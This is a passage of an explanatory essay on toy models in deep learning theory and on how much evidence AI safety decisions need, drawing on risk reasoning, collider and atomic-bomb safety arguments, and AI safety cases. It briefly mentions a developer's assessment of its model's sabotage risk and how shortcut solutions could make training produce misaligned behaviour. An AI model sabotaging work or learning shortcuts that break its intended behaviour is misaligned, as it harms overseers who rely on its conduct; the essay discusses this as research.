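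A limit is also of little use if networks approach it too slowly. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that the best learning rate may converge even when tuning a small network is not an efficient way to choose the rate for a large one, and that longer training makes the problem harder. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research finds that transferring the rate in this way works mainly in the early stages. To extend it, engineers also have to adjust weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports disagreement about whether settings carry over from shallow to deep networks at all.

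The result is impressive, but these modest qualifications show how specific it is. The theory gives a rule for changing one setting with width so that training stays comparable. It does not imply that a wide and a narrow network will learn the same things, and a 6.7-billion-weight language model can do much that a 40-million-weight model cannot.

### Do networks compress their inputs?

In the information bottleneck dispute, researchers changed an assumption and then disagreed about what the change had shown. The physicist and computer scientist Naftali Tishby had proposed with two colleagues in 1999 that a good summary T of some input X should keep what is useful for predicting Y and discard the rest. Formally, it should minimize

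I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much prediction matters relative to brevity. A perfect summary of a photograph for someone who only wants to know whether it shows a cat would be a single bit.

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that neural networks find such summaries by themselves. They trained small networks on an artificial task with 12 binary inputs, or 4,096 possible patterns. The hidden layers gained information about the correct answer early in training, then lost information about the input over a much longer phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of the training steps and believed it explained why networks do well on examples they have not seen.

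Their networks used the activation function tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. To estimate information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each output fell into. Suppose a single neuron's input x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its output is tanh(wx). With w = 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the bins and carry about 4.9 bits, nearly the maximum for 30 bins. With w = 100, nearly 99 per cent of the outputs fall into the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops to little more than 1 bit. Weights tend to grow during training, and that alone will lower the estimate.

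ReLU, unlike tanh, has no upper limit. When it replaces tanh and the bins keep the same width, the information rises from less than 4 bits to nearly 7 as w grows from 1 to 100.

Andrew Saxe and six colleagues tested this on whole networks in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). Their tanh networks compressed, even with the randomness removed from training. Their ReLU networks generally did not compress but could still do well on new examples. The researchers concluded that compression came mainly from the flat ends of the tanh curve and had no clear causal link to performance on new data. They did find that networks can discard the part of an input that is irrelevant to the task, even when total information about the input does not fall.

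Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied that the ReLU networks compressed too and that the critics had estimated the information badly. Later research partly supported them. In 2019 Ivan Chelombiev, Conor Houghton and Cian O'Donnell used bins that adapt to the range of each layer's outputs, and found that compression does not require an activation function with flat ends. But the amount of compression varied a lot between activation functions and even between random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better performance on new data.

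Both sides face another difficulty. If no two of the 4,096 patterns produce exactly the same activity in a layer, that activity always identifies the pattern, and the true information stays at 12 bits throughout training. In 2019 Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued that binned estimates for such networks measure clustering rather than information. Clustering is the tendency of a layer's responses to similar inputs to bunch together. It is real and may well be important, but how much of it an estimate detects depends on the bins.

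The original claim, that networks in general learn by compressing and generalize because of it, failed these tests. Saxe and his colleagues were right that a result from tanh networks did not automatically apply to other networks. But their test did not isolate the effect of the activation function, because changing it also changed what the bins measured. This matters for safety because an engineer who wanted to use compression as a sign that a network had stopped memorizing its training data would get different readings from different bins, with no agreed way to choose between them.

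### Model collapse and the assumption that old data disappear

As AI-written text spreads across the internet, later systems will train partly on the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that this can make each generation worse than the last. Rare kinds of data vanish first, and eventually the output barely resembles the original data. They demonstrated the effect in language models and explained it with a toy model simple enough to work through here.

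Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve of variance 1. We fit a new bell curve to them using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean, then draw the next 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The numbers always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average 1 per cent too small. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, and after 100 generations about 37 per cent is left (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In a curve that narrow, with the original mean, the share of values more than three original standard deviations out falls from 2.7 in a thousand to less than one in a million.

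Several assumptions could be responsible, and it is easy to vary them:

| Change to the toy model | Expected variance after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 10,000 numbers per generation | 99% |
| Divide by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance | 100% |
| 10 of the 100 numbers always come from the original curve | about 95% |
| Keep all earlier numbers and add 100 new ones each time | about 98% |

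Dividing by 99, the textbook correction for the bias, keeps the average variance from falling, but only because a few runs have a very large variance. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36 per cent with the correction and about 13 per cent without it. The collapse therefore happens with either formula, though it does depend on how old data is treated.

When all earlier numbers stay in the pool, the new ones make up 1/t of it in generation t, so they can shift its mean only slightly. Each generation t multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100t²), which is 0.99 in the first generation, 0.9975 in the second and about 0.9989 in the third. These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product never falls below 0.98.

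Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). If new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the old data stay, the error is at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times its value in the first generation. They also trained language models, image generators and models of molecules both ways. Performance got worse over the generations when new data replaced the old, and this decline largely stopped when the data accumulated. The internet is closer to the second case, because people usually publish new text without deleting the old. Shumailov and colleagues had also found only minor degradation in their language models when they kept a tenth of the original data.

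Accumulation requires more computing power in each generation, because the pool keeps growing, and the result does not show that generated data are as good as real data. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that in a regression problem, even one generated example in a thousand can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that do not match how developers train their systems.

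By then, much of the disagreement was about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that errors need not grow without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues show that progress may stall. Both can be true. These toy models also leave out filtering, although developers often discard poor output before training on it. Filtering could help by removing errors, or do harm by removing the rare cases that already tend to disappear first.

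Toy models can't predict how much generated text a particular language model can be trained on before it degrades. But a developer deciding whether to keep its original data doesn't need that number. Storage is cheap compared with training, and in the bell-curve model, drawing even a tenth of each generation's data from the original source prevents most of the loss.

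## How much support a safety decision needs from a model

How good a model has to be depends on what people use it for and what happens if it is wrong. A rough model of collapse is enough to justify keeping old training data, but a decision to release an AI system that might do serious harm needs much better support.

### Fit for a particular use

In 2020 the philosopher Wendy Parker defended the view that we should judge a model by its adequacy for a purpose, meaning whether people who use it for that purpose will achieve it. Asking whether a model is true makes little sense, because modellers usually know that some of its assumptions are false. A good match with observations is limited evidence of adequacy, because the model can still be badly wrong about something else.

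Safety decisions nearly always need a model to be reliable, which Parker distinguishes from succeeding on one occasion. Suppose forecasters want to know whether a hurricane will raise the sea above a dangerous level at some point on the coast within 48 hours. A model that predicts this correctly for one storm was adequate on that occasion, possibly by luck. To be adequate for routine forecasting, it has to be very likely to predict this correctly whenever forecasters run it in their usual way and in a climate like today's.

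A model's reliability depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as on how well the model fits its target. An idealization might be harmless with precise starting data but amplify the errors in rough data, so the same model could be adequate in one laboratory but not in another. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) argues that the adequacy-for-purpose approach can break down when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. Toy models of neural networks could have a similar problem, because a physicist who publishes one rarely knows which network an engineer will apply it to, or why.

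The best evidence that a model is adequate for a purpose is a direct test, but often nobody can run one. Engineers don't want to wait for a reactor breach to find out whether their model predicts how radioactive material would spread. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but success on flat ground is only weak evidence that it will work for a reactor surrounded by hills. Parker suggests that if it remains unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, we should look for an easier purpose that is still useful, such as showing what could happen instead of predicting what will happen to within a given margin of error.

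### The cost of each kind of error

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence alone cannot determine how reliable a hypothesis must be before a scientist accepts it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

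In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In research on dioxin, pathologists had to decide whether borderline growths on slides of rat liver were cancerous. Counting too many as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, and counting too few could leave people exposed to a poison. Modellers face the same problem when they choose idealizations. When a model is used to support an assurance of safety, an infinite-width limit that freezes a network's features is a more dangerous choice than one that lets them change, because freezing them can remove a hazard from the model.

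Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can state probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already answered that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Isaac Levi objected that only decisions about how to act depend on values, whereas scientists just have to decide what to believe. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) concedes that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, return to adequacy for purpose and propose that the purpose against which scientists assess a model should include practical goals.

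Jeffrey's division of labour would suit a release decision well if modellers could supply the probabilities, but toy models seldom come with any. Anyone who relies on a toy model therefore has to judge how far to trust it, and how much trust is enough should depend on the stakes.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Where someone can at least estimate a probability, a simple rule connects it to the stakes. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss if harm occurs without it, and p the probability of that harm. Assume for now that the precaution always works. Taking it then costs C whatever happens, and going without it costs pL on average. The precaution is cheaper on average if C < pL, or

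p > C/L.

A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000 is worth taking if the probability of harm exceeds 0.001. If it works only half the time, it prevents half as much loss on average, so the threshold doubles to 0.002.

The probability of harm needed to justify a precaution depends as much on the precaution's cost as on the possible loss. Suppose the possible loss is 1,000, an extra test costs 1, a delay costs 50 and cancelling the system costs 400. The threshold probabilities are then 0.001, 0.05 and 0.4. A probability of 0.1 would justify the test or the delay if either was enough to prevent the harm, but not cancelling the system.

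Even a doubtful model can justify a minor precaution. Suppose a developer would test its system for a failure if the probability of harm were at least 0.1 per cent. A toy network shows such a failure, and the developer sees a 2 per cent chance that its own system can fail in the same way and a 10 per cent chance of harm if it can. The probability of harm is then 0.2 per cent, which is enough to justify the test. To justify skipping it, the developer would have to show that the probability is below 0.1 per cent, and a toy model that behaves well is only weak evidence of that.

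The rule assumes that all losses can be measured on one scale, and its result depends on whose losses are counted. If a failure would mean a loss of 1,000 for the public but only 100 for the developer, the developer's threshold is 0.01, ten times too high from the public's point of view. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a large chance of a small one when the average loss is equal. Some people reject this because they consider catastrophes worse than the average loss suggests, so they would act at even lower probabilities.

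*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI. The bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking a concern seriously, even if the probabilities are imprecise and contested, as they were when engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then block anything by describing a large enough disaster. The paper replies that this doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people put forward are far from tiny. This is a fair reply for AI risk in general, but less so for a particular failure found in a toy model, because the probability of that failure could well be tiny.

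### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

When a model implies a very low risk, the main danger is often that the model doesn't apply. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the harm and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A risk calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of harm if the argument is sound. Suppose a model implies that an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some harm. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model doesn't apply to the system, and in that case harm is 10 per cent likely. The total is

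0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005.

The total of 0.005 is five times the threshold of 0.001, so the model can't support releasing the system without the precaution. Even if the theorist refined the calculation within the model and got one in a billion, the total would still be 0.005. To get below 0.001, the developer would need to reduce the chance that the model doesn't apply from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

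The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the model does not apply. A reasonable starting point is the risk the developer would assume without the model. With that value, a model that has a 5 per cent chance of not applying can reduce the estimated risk at most twentyfold, however low the risk it predicts.

Under the formula, a warning requires much less confidence in the model than a reassurance does. If a model implies that harm is 50 per cent likely but has only a 5 per cent chance of applying, the first term alone is 0.025, or 25 times the threshold.

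Ord and colleagues distinguish three possible faults. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Calculation errors are common even when lives are at stake. In the hospital studies they cite, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. Toy models are relatively safe from such errors because they are simple enough for others to check. The greater risk is that a toy model doesn't represent the real network well enough. If a calculation is 99.9 per cent certain to be correct but the model has only an 80 per cent chance of being adequate, checking the algebra again would barely increase confidence in the conclusion.

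Ord and colleagues' most detailed example is the safety of particle colliders. Before a collider called RHIC opened in New York State, some people feared it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, based on the fact that stars survive even though cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the two-in-a-billion figure.

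After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety report. Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held, but RHIC's operators had relied on a flawed report until then.

In a later debate about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small has no practical effect on the total risk estimate, because no argument is that certain to be sound. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave a better answer in their published analysis, which Ord and colleagues praise for its several layers. Black holes of this kind should evaporate at once. If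 they didn't, they should still keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would produce dangerous ones too. If that was also wrong, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Layers help to the extent that they can fail independently. If two independent arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent, and the second term in the AI example drops from 0.005 to 0.00025, which would be low enough. But if both arguments share an assumption that has a 2 per cent chance of being false, the term is at least 0.002. Two toy models that make the same idealization therefore offer much less protection than they seem to.

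Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion could still become about one in ten million.

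### Igniting the atmosphere

Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Edward Teller had raised this fear at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. The fear was that the bomb could be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the heat from this fusion could fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere burned.

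The project's physicists had dismissed the danger before the first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, which remained secret until 1973. Their model compared the energy that fusion adds to the air with the energy that hot electrons lose as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away.

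Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that each reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions. They also assumed that all the energy would stay where it was produced, although fast particles would carry some of it off. In the more pessimistic of two calculations, they ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps most nuclei apart.

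Radiation losses would still "always overcompensate the gains", according to a summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was narrowest at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would take an estimated total of over a thousand tonnes of fissile material, with every atom split. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium.

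This model would have been useless for predicting how hot the air around a bomb gets, but it was adequate for its purpose because its simplifications all made ignition look more likely than it was. For example, if the true reaction rate was a tenth of the assumed one, the narrowest margin would be 16 rather than 1.6. The physicists could build such a model because they knew which way each simplification pushed the result. Nobody knows this for most idealizations of neural networks. Removing the nonlinearity from a network, or making the network infinitely wide, may make a particular failure more likely or rule it out.

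In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* says it is hard to understand how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been one. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him as saying, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

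In terms of the formula, Bethe was saying that P(X | A) is zero, which still leaves the chance that the argument is wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more cautious and ended their report by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Overestimating known dangers does not protect against unknown ones. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues conclude that conservative estimates are not enough and that a safety argument must also allow for errors in the model itself.

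### Putting a date on a collapse

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used a very simple model to estimate that it would collapse around 2065, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2037 to 2109.

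Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used an indirect index that goes back to 1870. It consists of sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic, minus twice the global average, both measured relative to their usual values. They modelled this index, X, as

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB,

where A and m are constants and σ dB is random noise. As long as λ is negative, X has a stable value to which it tends to return after a disturbance. As λ rises towards zero, this tendency weakens and the fluctuations grow. At zero the stable value disappears and the circulation collapses. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that λ had risen in a straight line since about 1924 and would continue to do so.

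Away from the collapse itself, the size of the fluctuations shows how far λ has moved. If γ² is the variance of X, then approximately

A|λ| = (σ²/4γ²)².

A modest error in the variance can shift the date by decades. Suppose the noise stays the same and the variance grows by half over 70 years. The right-hand side falls to 44 per cent of its original value, so λ has gone 56 per cent of the way to zero and will take another 56 years to get there. If the variance really grew by only a quarter, λ has gone just 36 per cent of the way and needs another 124 years.

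There is a good reason to use this equation, which is that very different systems follow it near this type of transition, called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. But like a shared critical exponent, a shared equation doesn't determine where the transition is. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) also objects that the equation may hold only very close to the transition, whereas the forecast relies on it much further away.

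Ben-Yami and colleagues tested the forecasting method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that can't collapse. The method gave a collapse date for every record because it assumes a collapse will happen.

Ben-Yami and colleagues also applied the method to other data. In the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, the variance increases partly because early measurements are sparse and the procedure for filling the gaps smooths out fluctuations. Calculating the same index from another standard dataset moved the estimated date to the 3000s, and also changing the index moved it beyond the year 4700. Ben-Yami and colleagues conclude that, given the uncertainty in the observations, the possible dates range from 2050 to never.

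Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had checked the model's fit and found it good, but that didn't make any of this obvious. Ben-Yami and colleagues found a similarly good fit with data from a slightly more complicated ocean model, for which the method tended to predict the collapse too early. There was also a hint of trouble in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's own checks, where subtracting the global temperature once instead of twice moved the estimate to 2123, outside their original interval. They said openly that their result assumes the model is approximately correct. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the interval describes the uncertainty if the argument is sound and leaves out the chance that it isn't.

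The critics agree that the circulation may be losing stability. They find signs of this in more robust measures, such as how slowly fluctuations die away. Other researchers look for physical signs of collapse. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a complex climate model and found a warning sign in the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that the Gulf Stream in a detailed ocean simulation jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. They take the slower northward drift that satellites have recorded since 1993 as indirect evidence that the circulation is already weakening.

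Signs of lost stability may be enough for a government deciding whether to cut emissions, since a collapse would be so damaging that even a low probability justifies action. But the 2023 forecast is not adequate for a planner who needs to know in which decade to prepare for a colder climate. The same distinction applies to AI. Before developers use a transition model to predict when a dangerous ability will appear in training, they should check whether it also predicts a time for training runs in which the ability never appears.

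### Safety cases and what AI developers rely on

In many industries, engineers have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the case by breaking an overall claim of safety into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that others can check.

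A safety case can be wrong too. In 2005, engineers completed a safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. The next year, one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the engineers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, adapts the safety case to AI. It describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. A toy model could contribute to any of the first three. But the safety case would also need a separate claim that the toy model applies to the system in question, because that is the most doubtful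 step in the argument. This claim would need its own evidence and an estimate of the chance that it is false.

AI developers' best-known safety documents from 2025 do not rely on physics-style theory. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September, both define dangerous levels of capability. The companies rely mainly on tests and expert judgement to decide whether a system has reached one and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind also reviews a safety case before it releases a system that has reached such a level. In October, Anthropic reported that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. Its evidence came from tests of the model's behaviour, limits on what the model could do, and monitoring.

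Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closest to using such a theory. In its 2025 versions, a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure based on scaling trends, was one trigger for a full new assessment. The measure helped determine when Anthropic would test a model, but the decision to release it depended on the test results.

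## Singular learning theory and the claim that training passes through detectable phases

Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of how models with redundant parameters learn from data. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed it over more than two decades. Since the early 2020s, a group of AI safety researchers has applied it to neural networks. They hope to detect when a network forms new internal structures during training, and eventually to control which structures form.

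### Redundant weights and the learning coefficient

Much of classical statistics assumes that any change in a model's parameters changes its predictions. Neural networks break this assumption. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the function the network computes. If a neuron always outputs zero, the weights out of it can take any value without changing the predictions. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular.

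The doubling trick works in every ReLU network, so we learn little about any particular network from it. Other redundancies depend on how a network solves its task, and Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures them. Near a solution, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss occupy a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ.

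If the loss rises as the square of the distance in each of d independent directions, λ is d/2. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician who leads much of the work applying the theory to neural networks, describes a model with ten weights whose loss is a sum of only eight squares. Two weights can vary without changing the loss, so λ is 4 instead of 5. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds only 1/4 to λ. A low λ means many nearby settings do almost equally well, and such a solution is simple in the theory's sense.

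### How more data can make a learner switch

Watanabe's main results concern a Bayesian learner, which doesn't settle on one set of weights but assigns a probability to every possible set. After n examples, a setting with average loss L has a probability proportional to e^(−nL), multiplied by whatever probability it had at the start. To find the probability of a whole region around a solution, one adds up the settings in it. Those whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, and the others fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The total is therefore about e^(−nL) n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy, a term from physics:

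F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Learning favors the region with the lowest free energy. As the amount of data grows, the loss term increases faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution can have the lowest free energy when data are scarce but be replaced by a more accurate one later.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a learning coefficient 5 higher. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 5 log n, or n/log n = 500, which gives n ≈ 4,170. At 3,900 examples the simple solution is still about ten times more probable, and at 4,430 the complex solution is about ten times more probable. The learner switches from the simple solution to the complex one within about 530 examples, although neither solution has changed.

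The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n. If these terms differed by 10 between the two solutions, the switch could happen anywhere from about 3,000 to 5,300 examples. The form of the transition is easier to predict than its location, as with a universality class.

Ordinary training, however, adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss. Researchers who apply the theory use the number of training steps as a stand-in for n, but Murfet told AXRP that nobody has rigorously justified this substitution.

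### The safety argument and the steam engine

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that AI alignment requires understanding how training data shape a network's internal structure. Two networks can do equally well in training while computing their answers in different ways, and then behave differently in new situations. Standard tests may fail to tell them apart. Most alignment methods change the data a network learns from, for instance by adding human ratings of its answers. But developers don't understand well how the data influence the internal structure, or how that structure determines behaviour in new situations.

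Suppose the behaviour developers want has the lowest possible loss but is complex, while a shortcut has a slightly higher loss and a lower λ. The free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner with too little data will prefer the shortcut, even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues as a sign that ordinary training can act similarly. In it, small transformers (the type of network behind language models) first approached a general method for a regression task and later moved to a solution that had memorized the training tasks. The general method had the lower estimated λ, so the theory predicts this order.

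This is a good explanation of how misalignment could arise. Applying it to a particular language model would also require evidence that the intended behaviour has a higher λ than the shortcut, because Carroll's example shows that the simpler solution can be the better one.

In his 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus compares AI safety to the early safety of steam boilers. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. A committee of the House of Commons recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and asked for research into what happens at higher pressures. Thermodynamics came decades later. Hoogland compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's AI systems and pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. He thinks a theory of learning has to follow, as thermodynamics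 did.

The steam boiler story supports research into theory, but it also shows that the first safety measures didn't require it. Simon and colleagues, who also cite steam engines as a technology that preceded its science, say that theory still plays little role in everyday deep learning practice. Nuclear power, the example Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use, makes a stronger case for theory because nobody could run a reactor safely without nuclear physics. It is hard to say in advance whether AI safety will need theory from the start, as reactor safety did, or can begin without it, as boiler safety did.

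### Stages in small models, smooth curves in large ones

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Mathematicians have exact values for deep linear networks, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) was still deriving limits on λ for networks with only three layers. Researchers therefore estimate it. They start from the trained weights and let them wander at random, with a pull towards low loss and another back to the starting point. They then compute

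λ̂ = nβ (average loss while wandering − loss at the start),

where β controls how freely the weights wander. If many directions are tightly constrained, the loss rises a lot and the estimate is high.

Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues used this estimate to follow a language model with 3 million weights through training. The model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which move information between words. According to AXRP, its training divided into four or five stages that were mostly invisible in the loss. Murfet said that without the other measurements, finding these stages in the loss curve would have felt like reading tea leaves. The model first learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, a group of heads called the induction circuit predicts "cat" when "the" appears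 again.

This is the best-known study in developmental interpretability, which tries to understand networks by watching their structure form. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that researchers mostly found the transitions after training and matched them to events they already knew about, and that nobody had yet predicted one before it happened.

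The stages are also harder to see in larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated λ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, using published copies saved throughout training. In all but the smallest models (14 to 70 million weights), the estimate rose smoothly. Many small transitions at different times could add up to a smooth curve, but an estimate for the whole model would not reveal them.

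The estimates seem to measure something real. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. The number of distinct weight values remaining at that point rose almost linearly with λ̂ over much of training (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Both quantities increase during training, so some agreement is unsurprising, but the close fit is still encouraging. However, the estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which the researchers call unrealistic. The estimates also changed with the choice of β. For both reasons, the researchers compare values only within one model, using the same settings throughout.

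### A test against known circuits

If λ shows what a network has learned, it should change when the components that perform a task form. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on a Pythia model with a billion weights, using the task of closing nested brackets in the right order. They disabled and altered parts of the model to identify 26 components that mattered for the task. They then measured how steeply the loss rose around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training.

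When a component's effect on the output changed, this steepness tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation between each component's steepness and the typical effect of all components was almost as high, at 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. A monitor based on steepness might therefore show that something was changing without showing where. Another measure, of how sensitive the output is to scaling a component up or down, was much more specific to individual components.

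At the end of training, ranking the components by estimated λ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of disabling them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit. Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its normal size and changed the model's predictions. Estimates made this way therefore partly describe networks that no longer behave like the trained one.

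### Using the measurements to choose training data

The theory's supporters also want to steer training. They borrow the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it measures how much a magnet's magnetization responds to an outside field. For a neural network, it measures how much some property φ would change if a training example became slightly more common. Researchers can calculate this without retraining. They let the weights wander as before and use

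χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance, ℓ is the loss on that example and L is the average loss. If the settings that do well on the example also tend to have a high φ, adding more such examples should raise φ.

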